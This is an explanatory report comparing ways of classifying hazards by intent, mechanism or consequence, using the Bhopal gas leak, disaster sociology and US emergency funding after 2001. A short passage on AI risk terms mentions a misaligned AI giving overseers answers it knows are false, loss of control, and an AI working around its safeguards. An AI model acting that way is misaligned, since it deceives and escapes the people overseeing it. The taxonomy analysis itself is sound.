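# Should AI risk taxonomies sort hazards by intent or by mechanism?

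## What it means to sort a hazard by intent, by mechanism or by consequence

National emergency agencies list hazards such as floods, pandemics and terrorist attacks, and AI companies list hazards such as hackers misusing their models and models misbehaving on their own. A list like this is a taxonomy if it has named classes and stated rules for assigning hazards to them. The rules matter because a single event can often fit several classes. Emergency managers have argued for decades over whether a deliberate attack belongs in the same class as an accident that does the same damage, and AI researchers now face a similar choice.

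The standard definition of a hazard, from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), is any "process, phenomenon or human activity" that may cause death, injury, damage or disruption (*Hazard*, in the glossary that the UN General Assembly adopted in 2017). How much harm follows also depends on exposure and vulnerability. Exposure means the people, housing and infrastructure in the hazard's way (UNDRR, *Exposure*, 2017). A cyclone over empty ocean, for example, is still a hazard, but almost nothing is exposed to it. Vulnerability means the physical, social, economic and environmental conditions that make the exposed people and things easier to hurt (UNDRR, *Vulnerability*, 2017).

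A taxonomy can sort hazards by intent, mechanism or consequence. Intent is whether anyone meant the harm. Mechanism is the chain of steps that produces the harm, whoever or whatever started it. Consequence is the harm that results, measured in deaths, losses, disrupted services or time to recover.

Sorting by mechanism groups hazards that the same precaution could prevent, while sorting by consequence groups hazards that need the same response. The two are easy to confuse because neither considers motive. Suppose an earthquake cracks a chlorine tank in one town and a lorry crashes into a chlorine tank in another. Earthquake bracing would not have prevented the crash, but both towns need the same sirens and hospital beds. Real hazards can be harder to sort. A tsunami usually starts as an undersea earthquake and arrives as a coastal flood, and UNDRR admits that tsunamis are "difficult to categorize".

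Disaster managers mostly compare sorting by intent with sorting by consequence. They ask whether terrorism needs its own plans and budget when the victims of a bomb need the same ambulances as the victims of a gas explosion. Writers on AI risk mostly compare intent with mechanism, because they are usually trying to prevent failures. A good argument for sorting by consequence may not support sorting by mechanism, so a lesson from emergency management does not apply directly to AI.

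### Bhopal, 1984

The gas leak at Bhopal, in central India, is a useful test because people still disagree about whether anyone caused it on purpose. The Indian subsidiary of Union Carbide, an American chemical company, made pesticide there and stored methyl isocyanate (MIC), a volatile and highly toxic liquid, in large underground tanks. On the night of 2–3 December 1984, about a tonne of water got into a tank holding some 40 tonnes of MIC. *Remembering Bhopal 40 years on* (2024), a special issue of the process-safety journal *Loss Prevention Bulletin*, reports that the water and MIC reacted violently in the presence of iron, pressure rose until the relief valve opened, and a toxic cloud spread over the city. The Indian government later put the toll at 15,248 dead and 554,895 injured.

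How the water got into the tank is disputed. In March 1985 the head of Union Carbide's investigation told reporters that someone could have introduced it "inadvertently or deliberately", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Water in Tank Blamed for Bhopal Toxic Gas Disaster*. By December the company had settled on sabotage. Its chairman, Warren Anderson, told employees that the evidence pointed to "a deliberate act by a person on the scene", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Carbide’s Sabotage Theory at Bhopal Angers Indians*. Srinivas Varadarajan, who led the Indian government's scientific inquiry, saw no chance of sabotage. His team blamed the needless storage of large quantities of MIC, careless design, and inadequate instruments and controls.

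The two sides still agreed that water had reacted with MIC in that tank. According to the Loss Prevention Bulletin, both also found that nobody had fitted the metal blanks meant to keep washing water out of the tanks, that the tank alarms did not work, that the refrigeration system had no refrigerant, and that the flare tower for burning off escaping gas was out of service.

Macleod (2014), in *Impressions of Bhopal*, counted four competing theories of what caused the Bhopal gas leak. In the official Indian account, water ran back along the pipes while workers washed a filter more than a hundred metres from the tank. Alternatively, a disgruntled employee might have connected a hose to the tank, contaminants might have seeped in over several weeks, or a worker might have connected a water line after mistaking it for a nitrogen line. None of these theories is firmly established. Critics of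 the official account point to closed valves and too little water pressure, while the evidence for sabotage is circumstantial and everyone on shift that night contested it.

A fifth theory comes from the reliability engineer Kenneth Bloch, who thinks that operators were trying to clean a leaking valve directly above the tank. In his account, they ran water into the pipe and relied on a single closed valve to keep it out of the tank, but that valve leaked too. Under the sabotage theory, Union Carbide's consultant, Ashok Kalelkar, concluded in 1988 "with virtual certainty" that the water had come through a hose connected directly to the tank. The two accounts put a hose in nearly the same place but differ in what the person holding it was trying to do, so they are nearly the same event when sorted by mechanism and very different events when sorted by intent.

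The emergency response would have been the same under every theory of how the water got into the tank. People needed a warning and some idea of which way to run, and Macleod thinks a wet cloth over the mouth and nose might have saved many of them. Broughton (2005) reports in *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath* that Bhopal had four major hospitals, too few doctors and no system for mass casualties. Doctors didn't need to know who had let the water in, but they did need to know which chemicals had leaked. Some victims showed signs of cyanide poisoning, and many improved on sodium thiosulfate, a drug that works against cyanide but not against MIC. Union Carbide denied that the cloud contained cyanide.

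Guilt and liability did depend on intent, which made the facts harder to establish. When Union Carbide hardened its position, a New York judge was about to consider whether American courts should hear the victims' claims. The company's research director in Bhopal told the Los Angeles Times that both sides had to say what they were saying, because the government needed the design to be defective and the company needed it to be perfect. The Loss Prevention Bulletin quotes a 1986 press report that Indian government lawyers feared an inquiry that spread the blame would reduce the compensation. The state government had ended its judicial inquiry the month before. Union Carbide has continued to attribute the leak to sabotage.

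The choice of preventive measures depends only partly on which cause one accepts. Someone who blames sabotage will want to control who can reach the tank and its fittings, and perhaps to repair relations between workers and managers. Someone who blames negligence will want trained crews and enough maintenance staff to fit the blanks. But Macleod argues that, "whatever the cause", a less full tank, working refrigeration, a lit flare and a running scrubber (the device that neutralises escaping gas) would have prevented the catastrophe or made it much less severe. Better evidence for this comes from a former Union Carbide employee writing in JPT's *Bhopal*, who thinks sabotage was the likely cause but lists nearly the same missing safeguards.

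The company argued in 1985 that no safety system can protect against deliberate malice. This is partly right, since a saboteur can look for the one gap that an accident would probably miss. According to the article in JPT, the safeguards probably could not have coped with so much water even in working order, because gas probably flowed through the scrubber at four to five times the rate it was designed for. But the safeguards at Bhopal were already out of service before any saboteur could have arrived.

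### Degrees of intent

Sorting harms into sabotage and accident is too coarse. The Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal law, has four grades of blame, which Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* lists from worst to least bad: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. A person acts purposely if the harm is their "conscious object", in the words of the New Jersey Revised Statutes' *General requirements of culpability* (2022), and knowingly if they are practically certain that the harm will follow, whether or not they want it. LawShelf, a legal education site, gives the example of a woman who blows up an aeroplane to kill two of the hundred people on board, and so kills those two purposely and the other ninety-eight knowingly. A reckless person sees a serious risk and takes it anyway, while a negligent person misses a risk that a reasonable person would have seen.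 A harm is a pure accident if nobody could fairly have been expected to foresee it, and it ranks below all four grades.

Sorting by intent also requires choosing where "intentional" stops. The Model Penal Code, as reproduced by UMKC School of Law, uses "intentionally" to mean purposely and nothing weaker. By that definition the ninety-eight deaths are not intentional, though most people would call deaths from a bombing intentional.

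The criminal charge over Bhopal changed twice in twelve years, depending on what the accused were thought to have known, although the chemical reaction, the gas and the deaths were the same under each charge. Police opened the case on the day of the leak as causing death by negligence. Federal investigators then pressed for culpable homicide, which in Indian law requires at least the knowledge that an act is likely to kill, and a trial judge framed charges on that basis in 1993. The Supreme Court of India threw out those charges in *Keshub Mahindra vs. State of Madhya Pradesh* (1996). The prosecution had never suggested that the accused meant to kill anyone, and the judges found no evidence that they knew running the plant that night was likely to cause deaths. The court sent the case back for trial as death by negligence, which carried a maximum sentence of two years. In 2010, Macleod writes,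 a court convicted eight former executives of the Indian subsidiary, one of whom had already died. The other seven were each sentenced to two years and fined about $2,100, and they got bail immediately.

Even under the sabotage theory, nobody meant to harm the people of Bhopal. The article in JPT supposes that the worker wanted to ruin a batch of MIC. Such a worker would have spoiled the batch on purpose, but may have been reckless, negligent or simply ignorant about the danger to people. Varadarajan made a similar point when he told the Los Angeles Times that the safety manuals his team recovered did not mention the danger of water, and asked why a saboteur would know more than the company's own engineers. However, the Loss Prevention Bulletin quotes a 1978 Union Carbide manual that does warn of it. A scheme that sorts by intent therefore has to specify whose intent it means, and towards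 which harm. With AI, the intent could be that of the developer, the user, an outsider or possibly the AI system itself.

### The four jobs of a taxonomy

People use taxonomies to decide what to assess, who is responsible, what to fund and what to count. Bhopal has an example of each.

Union Carbide's 1982 safety audit warned that equipment failure, operating problems or maintenance problems could cause a toxic release. The list was sensible but omitted malice, so it would not have prompted an auditor to ask who could get near the tank with a hose.

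At first, the courts dealt with responsibility. Later, the government also created standing duties by writing emergency planning rules for a named class of event, the chemical accident. *Establishing the National Institute for Research in Environmental Health, India* lists these rules, the 1996 *Chemical Accidents (Emergency Planning, Preparedness and Response) Rules*, among the legal changes that followed the disaster.

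Compensation for the Bhopal disaster depended on how injuries were classified. Broughton writes that the $470 million settlement of 1989 rested partly on a disputed claim that only 3,000 people had died and 102,000 had suffered permanent disabilities. According to the Loss Prevention Bulletin, lung damage was first classed as a minor injury but turned out to disable people permanently. These classes sorted injuries by consequence, so a scheme can do harm even if it leaves out intent.

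Harm at the plant was miscounted before the disaster as well as after it. When earlier leaks hurt workers, the plant usually recorded the leaks as losses of material, according to a former employee's book cited in the Loss Prevention Bulletin. The injury figures would therefore have made the plant look safer than it was. UNDRR's *Hazard definition and classification review* offers governments common definitions for counting, so that they can monitor their progress in reducing disaster risk.

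A court has to ask about intent, an engineer about mechanism and a hospital about consequence. One sorting rule probably won't suit all three, and people can't settle which rule is best until they agree on what the taxonomy is for.

### The main AI risk terms

In debates about AI risk, misuse is harm that a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause, as when a hacker uses one to attack a power station. An accident, or mistake, is harm that neither the people involved nor the AI system intended or knowingly caused. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI agent that runs a power grid and burns out a line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims, or behaves in ways, that its developers and users did not want. For example, it might give its overseers convincing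 answers that it knows to be false. Structural risk is harm that arises from incentives and interactions among many actors, with no single one to blame.

Shah and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, separate misuse from misalignment by asking which actor has bad intent, a choice that other researchers dispute. Shah and colleagues draw this distinction because stopping a hostile user takes different measures from stopping a hostile AI system. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) makes a similar split, pairing intentional risks with customer checks and the detection of malicious use, and unintentional risks with analysis of what caused a failure.

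*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls misalignment and misuse two "mechanisms of harm", but it distinguishes them by intent, as this report uses the term. In the paper's account, a misaligned system departs from the objectives people intended for it, while a misused system may accurately follow a harmful human purpose.

Loss of control, by contrast, is defined by its consequence: people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a narrower definition, which *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". Both definitions leave open whether anyone intended that outcome. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accordingly includes cases in which people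 deliberately release highly autonomous systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, however, classifies loss of control as a malfunction, separate from malicious use. That category is a poor fit for a system that someone released deliberately and that worked as designed.

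## How disaster researchers classified hazards, 1983 to 2004

### Intent in the 1983 study of technological hazards

In 1983 Christoph Hohenemser, Robert Kates and Paul Slovic published *The Nature of Technological Hazard* in *Science*. They scored technologies on physical and biological measures, one of which was intentionality. Kates later summarised the group's results in *Managing Technological Hazards* as five marks of an extremely hazardous technology. One is that people designed it to kill living things, as with chemical pesticides. Another is that it stays dangerous for a long time and its harm takes years to appear, as with asbestos. The other three are that it can cause a catastrophe, as jumbo jets can, that it harms people constantly and almost everywhere, as motor vehicles do, and that it might do global damage that nobody had yet measured, as with acid rain.

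Intent here means the designer's intent, and the intended victim is usually a pest. A pesticide gets the same score whether a farmer sprays it on a field or a murderer puts it in someone's food. The pesticide that Union Carbide made at Bhopal would also score the same whether a saboteur or a careless worker let water into the tank. A comparable measure for AI would separate a program designed to break into computers from a general chatbot that a criminal uses for the same purpose, while sorting by the user's intent would class both as misuse.

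Only the pesticide mark involves intent. The slow action of asbestos is part of its mechanism, and the other three marks mostly concern the size and spread of the harm. A technology can have several marks. For example, a pesticide that lasted for decades in the soil would share one with asbestos. The five marks therefore work better as a profile of each technology than as separate categories. A profile loses less information, but it doesn't settle which government department should deal with pesticides.

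Kates did not think that the most hazardous technologies were necessarily the most surprising. He suggested that surprise might come from the features that the sociologist Charles Perrow associated with high-hazard systems: complexity, the potential for catastrophe, and tight coupling, which means that the failure of one component starts a process that nobody can stop. Surprise might also come from interactions between biology and technology, as when insects become resistant to a pesticide. These surprises can occur without anyone intending harm, so an inspector who considered only possible attackers would miss them. Similarly, Union Carbide's 1982 auditors missed sabotage because they considered only what might break.

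### Quarantelli's case for generic planning

The American sociologist E. L. Quarantelli studied what people and organisations do once a disaster has begun, and he came to distrust sorting disasters by physical cause. His field had started from the assumption that causes hardly mattered. In the 1950s the US government funded disaster research to predict how people would behave after a nuclear attack, and it hoped to learn this from floods and tornadoes. Quarantelli's Disaster Research Center began its own studies in 1963 and eventually covered more than a hundred natural disasters.

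Disaster researchers call the physical cause of a disaster, such as an earthquake or a chemical explosion, its "agent". In *Different Types Of Disasters And Planning Implications* (1991), Quarantelli questioned the habit of thinking about and planning for disasters one agent at a time. He also challenged the division between natural disasters, or "acts of God", and technological ones. He wanted planners to think of disasters in general terms, as social events.

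He reasons that the problems in a disaster have two sources. Some come directly from the hazard, such as the need to warn people, search for survivors and treat the injured. Others come from the community's own effort to respond, and these look much the same after a flood as after an explosion, so a town can prepare for them once instead of separately for each type of disaster.

Quarantelli (1993), in *Disasters and Catastrophes*, described four ways in which a disaster differs from a routine emergency, and physical cause plays no part in any of them:

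- Responders have to deal with many more organisations than usual, including unfamiliar ones.
- Everyone loses some independence. People may have to take orders from a body that does not exist in normal times.
- Standards of behaviour change. Medical teams that normally aim for speed have to think more about spreading casualties fairly across the available hospitals, and rescuers may destroy property to save lives.
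- The line between public and private blurs, as officials take over goods, equipment and buildings without the usual legal process.

This is why he rejected some police officers' view that a disaster is just a bigger accident. A fire chief who plans for a disaster by ordering more fire engines would still be unprepared for the crowd of strangers who come to help.

Quarantelli sorted disasters by how badly they disrupt a community. What he called a catastrophe hits most of a community and several of its neighbours. His examples include typhoons in the Philippines and the area around the Chernobyl nuclear plant, so the class includes both natural and technological disasters. After an ordinary disaster, people who have lost their homes can usually stay with relatives nearby, and most police and fire stations still work. Neither was true in parts of southern Florida after Hurricane Andrew in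 1992. The hurricane damaged or destroyed the vast majority of houses in Homestead and badly damaged many of the buildings that the emergency services needed. A plan that relies on local responders may therefore work in an ordinary disaster but fail in a catastrophe, whatever the cause.

Generic planning is close to what emergency managers call the all-hazards approach, in which they build one set of shared capabilities and then add what particular hazards require. These additions can matter a lot. The doctors at Bhopal needed to know which chemicals had leaked, and no general plan could have included that information. Quarantelli himself observed that a chemical emergency, unlike a typical earthquake, can involve many dangers at once.

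### Conditions, characteristics and consequences

Quarantelli thought that researchers and planners kept confusing the conditions, characteristics and consequences of disasters. Conditions bring a disaster about, characteristics are what it is like while it is happening, and consequences are what results from it. If a neglected dam bursts above a town after heavy rain, the conditions include the neglect, the rain and the decision to build houses below the dam. The characteristics include the arrival of unfamiliar rescuers and the suspension of everyday rules. The consequences include the deaths and perhaps, years later, a stricter law on dams.

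Intent and mechanism are both conditions. The labels "natural" and "technological" also describe a condition, namely how a disaster began. A planner who uses these labels to decide how to respond is assuming that different conditions lead to different characteristics. That could be true, but it needs checking, and disaster researchers who compared natural with technological disasters reported no significant differences in how people behaved.

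Quarantelli used the division himself when he turned to prevention. He expected industrialisation to produce more and worse technological disasters, in addition to natural ones. Between 1960 and 1980, he wrote, the number of seagoing tankers carrying petrochemicals doubled and their tonnage rose sevenfold, so each accident could spill or burn more. He added that a town with no history of floods or earthquakes can still have a toxic spill if it lies near a road, railway or waterway.

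Quarantelli's case for generic planning is therefore much stronger for response than for prevention.

By about 2000 most of his colleagues had come to share his view of the divide between natural and technological hazards. Cutter (2001), in *American Hazardscapes*, reported that classifying hazards by origin was losing favour among researchers, partly because hazards arise from social, technological and natural systems acting together. According to the encyclopedia article *Disaster Research*, sociologists had almost abandoned the distinction. Some gave physical causes so little weight that they would count even a false rumour as a disaster if it disrupted social life enough. According to the same article, sociologists still disagreed about whether to count deliberate acts as disasters, and most did not want to.

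### Deliberate harm as a class of its own

Quarantelli sided with this majority. In *Disasters and Catastrophes* he left out riots, revolutions, wars, terrorist attacks, sabotage and product tampering. He did so partly because many such crises last longer and spread wider than a typical disaster, but mainly because at least one party explicitly intends to harm others.

The first reason is weak because a bombing can be over in a second, and Quarantelli was willing to apply his observations, at least in part, to droughts, which can last for years. The second reason is harder to reconcile with the rest of his scheme, because intent is a condition and he had warned against confusing conditions with characteristics. If an earthquake and a chemical explosion belong together because people respond to them similarly, a bomb and a gas explosion should belong together too, unless the bomber's intent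 changes the response.

Quarantelli had grounds for thinking that it does. Disaster sociologists distinguish consensus crises from conflict crises. In a consensus crisis, such as a flood, nearly everyone wants to save lives and get the town working again. In a conflict crisis, such as a riot, some people are trying to defeat others. A fire crew can assume that bystanders at a flood will help, but it may need a police escort at a riot. Quarantelli compared disasters with riots at length in a companion paper of 1993.

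On this view, the response depends on whether a hostile party is still active, and the intent behind the incident is at best a rough guide to that. If a poisoner has fled, doctors have much the same work as they would after an accidental poisoning, but a gunman who is still in the building changes what ambulance crews can do.

In 2003 Lori Peek and Jeannette Sutton extended Quarantelli's comparison to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and concluded that the attacks did not fit neatly into either type. They relied on secondary sources and studied only one event, so their conclusion may not hold for terrorism in general. The event was also unusual because the hijackers died in the crashes, so rescuers in New York did not have to work among active attackers, although nobody could be sure at first that the attacks were over. A siege would be a harder test of the idea that responders can treat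 an attack like any other disaster.

In 2004, David Alexander, another disaster researcher, put terrorism in a separate class, which he called "teleological" hazards, from the Greek word for purpose. Such a class is defined purely by intent. It groups a bombing with the deliberate release of a virus, though the two have almost nothing in common medically, and it separates that release from a natural outbreak of the same disease.

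A better argument for such a class comes from estimating risk. *Understanding Hazards and Risks*, a chapter of the book *Improving Risk Communication*, compares two areas that get equally severe hurricanes, one every 200 years and the other every 20 years. The hazard is the same in both, but the first area faces a tenth of the risk. This calculation works because hurricanes don't react to what people build. Terrorists can study the defences and pick another target, so their past attacks are a poorer guide to the next one, and protecting one building may move the danger to another. An analyst therefore needs a different method for an intelligent opponent than for a storm, even if a hospital can respond to both in the same way.

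That argument depends on whether the source of the harm can adapt to defences, not on whether it is malicious. An AI system that worked around its safeguards would be classed with human attackers, even if no person wanted it to do so. An AI system that failed in the same way whatever defences people used would be classed with storms.

### Does blame divide communities?

Some sociologists thought Quarantelli and his colleagues had dropped the natural–technological distinction too quickly. Kai Erikson and William Freudenburg argued that disasters with human causes, and contamination in particular, tend to divide communities because someone is to blame. Neighbours can put flood damage down to bad luck and help each other rebuild, but after a chemical leak they may split between those who want the company punished and those who work for it. The harm then continues through years of lawsuits and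 distrust.

Research on how people judge risks gives this some support. *Understanding Hazards and Risks* reproduces a list of seventeen factors that affect public concern, including the origin of the harm. People worry more about harm from "human actions or failures" than about harm from nature or God. According to the chapter, comparisons that ignore such factors are likely to backfire unless they are suitably qualified. For example, an official who correctly tells a town that its chemical plant kills fewer people than lightning may still fail to persuade residents that the plant is an acceptable risk.

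But origin is hard to separate from the other sixteen factors. People also worry more when effects are delayed, when they don't understand how the harm happens, when they distrust the responsible institutions, and when some people bear the risk while others get the benefits. A leaking waste dump has all of these features, while a tornado has few. If residents near a dump turn against each other, the cause could be blame or uncertainty about who has been poisoned. The list also concerns worry about a risk rather than division within a community.

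The two sides were partly talking about different events. Quarantelli wrote mainly about sudden disasters and said his observations applied less well to slow or diffuse ones, including poisoning from hazardous waste. The blame argument is strongest for those slow or diffuse disasters. The two sides were also looking at different periods. *Disaster Research* describes how the field began with behaviour during the emergency and only later broadened to recovery. People can cooperate on the night of an explosion and still be suing each other three years later.

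Another reply is that natural disasters have culprits too. Quarantelli argued that disasters are rooted in social changes that were under way before they struck. Earthquakes kill people mostly by bringing down buildings, and survivors can reasonably ask who built them and who approved the plans. If blame divides communities, it should sometimes divide them after earthquakes too, and classifying disasters as natural or technological would not predict when.

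If Erikson and Freudenburg are right, their argument supports separating human causes from natural ones, but not sorting by intent. People blame companies for negligence as well as malice, and the survivors at Bhopal had someone to blame under nearly every theory of the leak. Every AI failure has a human cause, so blame gives no reason to put misuse and misalignment in different classes, though it suggests that the public may react to both more strongly than the damage alone would predict.

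### How the choice of classes changes a ranking

Disaster sociologists mostly wanted classes that would help them explain behaviour. Governments also use classes to rank risks. Morgan, Florig and colleagues (2000), in *Categorizing Risks for Risk Ranking*, pointed out that anyone ranking risks must first group hazards into a manageable number of categories, and that the grouping requires value choices that can change the ranking.

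Suppose a country expects ten deaths a year from chlorine leaks and eight from floods, so chlorine ranks first. Officials then divide the leaks by intent and mechanism into road accidents with five deaths, equipment failures with four and sabotage with one. Floods now rank first, although the expected deaths have not changed. Sabotage ranks last and may get no attention. If the officials instead grouped sabotage of chlorine tanks with every other deliberate attack, the new class might rank above both floods and accidents.

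The officials cannot choose a list by looking at the numbers. They might split the leaks because different departments deal with roads and factories, or because they think the state has a special duty to protect people from attack. The second reason is a moral view, and people can disagree about it even if they accept the same death tolls.

Morgan and colleagues advised most organisations to group hazards first by the events that set off the harm, or by what gets released into the environment, and then to adjust the categories for other considerations. They also recommended trying several schemes and taking elements from each. Trying several schemes is sensible in a ranking exercise because it shows which results depend on the grouping. The advice is harder to follow in a budget, where each sum needs one label. The United States had to choose such labels when it expanded its counterterrorism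 spending after 2001.

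## Terrorism and other hazards in US emergency funding after 2001

Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US federal government did little to equip local emergency services. It offered guidance and modest grants to prepare for floods, hurricanes and earthquakes, and helped with relief afterwards. By 2005 it was giving first responders more than $3 billion a year, about 70% of it from programmes for terrorism. These figures come from *Homeland Security* (GAO-05-652), a 2005 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. *Homeland Security* also compares responders' needs for terrorist attacks with their needs for natural disasters and accidents, which makes it an unusually direct test of sorting hazards by intent.

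### How FEMA came to plan for all hazards

States and cities have the main legal responsibility for handling disasters in the United States, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) supports them when a disaster overwhelms them. FEMA used to concentrate on civil defence, or preparing for enemy attack, and had a poor reputation. The sociologist Kathleen Tierney recalls in *The Red Pill*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council from the weeks after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, that people called the agency a "turkey farm" for political appointees. In 1993, after Hurricane Andrew, an independent panel concluded that the country lacked the effective emergency management system it needed.

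That year James Lee Witt, a former state emergency manager, took over FEMA. According to Birkland's 2009 article *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era*, Witt moved it away from civil defence and towards cooperation with state and local agencies. He also promoted mitigation, which means acting before a disaster to reduce the damage, for example by enforcing building codes or keeping houses off flood plains.

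By 2001, American emergency managers had long favoured the all-hazards approach. According to the SSRC essay, this approach requires each community to assess its own vulnerabilities and to choose its plans for particular events according to their risk. GAO notes that FEMA had included terrorism in all-hazards planning long before 2001.

In 2003 FEMA became part of the new Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which merged all or part of 22 agencies and had about 180,000 employees. *Recent Developments in U.S. Homeland Security Policies* (Tierney, 2005), a paper from seven months before Hurricane Katrina, described what the agency lost. FEMA's director, who had in effect been a cabinet member, now worked under the DHS secretary. Much of the budget and authority for terrorism preparedness went to the Office for Domestic Preparedness, which had moved from the Justice Department and treated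 preparedness mainly as a job for law enforcement.

Officially, the government kept the all-hazards approach. Two presidential directives of 2003 told DHS to prepare for attacks, natural disasters and accidents together, though the second also asked for special emphasis on terrorism. GAO found that the national response plan that followed used general terms such as "incident management" without specifying a cause. Birkland nevertheless thinks the government replaced an all-hazards framework with a homeland security framework and then tried to apply the new framework to all hazards.

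DHS's planning scenarios give his view some support. DHS worked out what responders should be able to do from fifteen imagined disasters, twelve of which were terrorist attacks. The other three were an earthquake, a hurricane and an influenza pandemic. The list had no flood, though floods are the country's most frequent natural disaster. It included a chlorine tank explosion, but only one caused by an attack. According to the SSRC essay, the hurricane and the earthquake were added only after a few senior officials kept pressing for them.

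In response, DHS officials told GAO that the scenarios were meant to cover the full range of tasks responders might face, not to rank risks, so the list could leave out events for which responders already had well-tested plans. This is a sensible way to choose scenarios but a poor basis for a budget, because it ignores how likely each event is. GAO warned that it was not yet clear how DHS would decide which gaps in preparedness to fund first.

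### GAO's comparison of 36 capabilities

DHS first listed the more than 1,600 tasks that the fifteen scenarios would require. It judged about 300 of them critical and identified 36 capabilities that responders would need to perform those tasks, such as search and rescue, firefighting, and isolation and quarantine. GAO read the detailed definition of each capability and judged whether it was specific to terrorism or applied to all hazards. DHS officials reviewed the results and agreed with them.

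| Area of work | Specific to terrorism | All hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Common to all areas | 0 | 2 |
| Prevention | 5 | 0 |
| Protection | 1 | 4 |
| Response | 0 | 21 |
| Recovery | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 6 | 30 |

The auditors also interviewed officials from 69 first-responder departments in ten states, and their answers mostly fit the table. Of the 54 departments that answered a question about response, 37 said that responding to terrorism was similar to responding to other emergencies, and 31 of 51 said the same about recovery. Only a small majority, 29 of 52, said that prevention was different for terrorism. The departments were not a random sample, so these numbers may not hold for the rest of the country.

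One expert told the auditors that managing the scene at the Pentagon on 11 September had combined five familiar routines: those for a plane crash, a building fire, a collapsed structure, a crime scene and crowd control. Only the crime scene routine depended on the harm being intentional.

However, the figure of 30 out of 36 depends on how DHS grouped the tasks. DHS put responding to weapons of mass destruction under the same heading as responding to hazardous material spills, which made it an all-hazards capability by definition. If DHS had listed nerve gas separately from tanker spills, the count for terrorism would have been higher. The count could also have been lower. The one protection capability that DHS reserved for terrorism was guarding critical infrastructure, and GAO pointed out that much of this work also helps against other hazards. Shatterproof glass, for instance, protects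 people from both bombs and storms. Morgan and colleagues had found that risk rankings also depend on how the risks are grouped.

A count of capabilities also gives little indication of scale. GAO accepted that a large attack could require many more of these capabilities at once than a typical accident, and more people to provide them.

The result for prevention has a bigger problem, because DHS defined prevention as deterring terrorists, detecting them, keeping them out of the country and eliminating the threat they pose. Under that definition, no measure against accidents could count. GAO explained the result by saying that there is no known way to prevent hurricanes, earthquakes or tornadoes. That is true of those hazards, but engineers and inspectors routinely prevent train crashes and chemical leaks, and the safeguards Macleod lists as missing at Bhopal are ways to prevent an accident.

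The report shows that preventing terrorism takes different skills from responding to a disaster, but it doesn't show that only deliberate harm can be prevented. An unintended AI failure is more like a chemical leak than a hurricane, because people design, test and operate the system and can change how they do it. An AI agency that borrowed DHS's definition would have staff to catch malicious users, but nobody whose job was to prevent misalignment.

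### Where the grants went

GAO sorted grant programmes by the purpose Congress had given them. It classed three large programmes as terrorism grants: one for states, one for high-risk cities, and one to help police prevent attacks. The all-hazards group consisted mainly of the Emergency Management Performance Grant, which pays for state and local emergency planning, and grants to fire departments. The table gives the amounts in millions of dollars.

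| Fiscal year | Terrorism | All hazards | Total | Terrorism share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 130 | 103 | 233 | 56% |
| 2003 | 2,500 | 918 | 3,418 | 73% |
| 2004 | 2,925 | 1,000 | 3,925 | 75% |
| 2005 | 2,385 | 960 | 3,345 | 71% |
| 2006 (proposed) | 2,640 | 720 | 3,360 | 79% |

In 2002, when the total was $941 million, neither group got more than about 57% of it.

All-hazards grants also grew, to about nine times their 2001 level by 2005, while terrorism grants grew to about eighteen times theirs. On these figures, the new money for terrorism did not come out of all-hazards grants as a group. But of the $960 million in all-hazards grants in 2005, $715 million went to fire departments and only $180 million to the grant for emergency planning, so emergency managers could be short of money while the all-hazards total was rising.

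According to *Desert, Storm*, a Slate article excerpted by History News Network, FEMA's main grants for state and local emergency management fell from $270 million to $180 million between the September 11 attacks and August 2004, and money for mitigation fell by half. The $270 million is hard to reconcile with GAO's total of $103 million for all-hazards grants in 2001. The two sources must be counting different programmes, so the size of the cut is uncertain.

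The labels also made the spending look more divided than it was. A fire department could buy radios with terrorism money and use them at every fire. DHS officials told the auditors they expected this dual use. One official liked dual-use purchases because they kept equipment from "rotting on the shelf", and state and local officials said they had found a second use for most of what they received.

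Still, some useful projects did not qualify for funding. According to History News Network, Don Greene, an emergency manager in Shelby County, Alabama, got $250,000 for chemical warfare suits but no money for an emergency operations centre that would have improved communications during tornadoes. Managing such a centre was one of the 30 capabilities that apply to all hazards. Of the 39 departments that answered a GAO question on the subject, 31 disagreed that DHS's training, exercises and grants were focused on all hazards.

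### How much of the failure in Hurricane Katrina came from this?

Emergency managers gave several warnings before Katrina. In March 2004 Witt told Congress that FEMA could not have responded as well under him if there had been "layers of federal bureaucracy" between him and the White House. In April 2005 David Liebersbach, president of the state emergency managers' association, told a House committee that the heavy emphasis on terrorism could severely hamper the response to more likely events such as natural disasters. In July he wrote to two senators that FEMA's mission of preparing for all types of disaster had been "forgotten". History News Network reports that in mid-August, two weeks before Katrina struck, he and his colleagues told the Secretary of Homeland Security that the department was weakening emergency management.

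These warnings are better evidence than later criticism, since nobody could have adjusted them to fit what went wrong. They came from people whose budgets were at stake, but they fit other signs of what officials were focusing on. In September 2003, for example, 35 experts from intelligence, industry, the military and universities met to study how terrorists might exploit a hurricane.

Tierney made a broader criticism in January 2005. She argued that funding for particular threats encouraged police to plan with other police, and public health officials to plan with one another, although a disaster requires all of them to work together. She also cited William Waugh, an expert on emergency management policy, who objected to the Incident Command System, a standard chain of command for emergencies that DHS was making compulsory. Waugh thought it suited police and fire departments but not the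 many other groups that help in a disaster and have no such hierarchy. He may be right, but it is hard to blame this problem on the focus on terrorism. According to GAO, the system was first used for wildfires in California in the 1960s, and some fire and police officials said they had relied on it for years.

When Katrina hit on 29 August 2005, it overwhelmed state and local governments, and federal help was slow to arrive. Several of the failures had little to do with how the federal government sorted hazards. Levees and floodwalls gave way across New Orleans, and first-responder grants do not pay for levees. Birkland writes that the mayor and his staff did not follow the city's emergency plan. DHS had also not simply overlooked hurricanes, since a major hurricane was one of the fifteen national scenarios.

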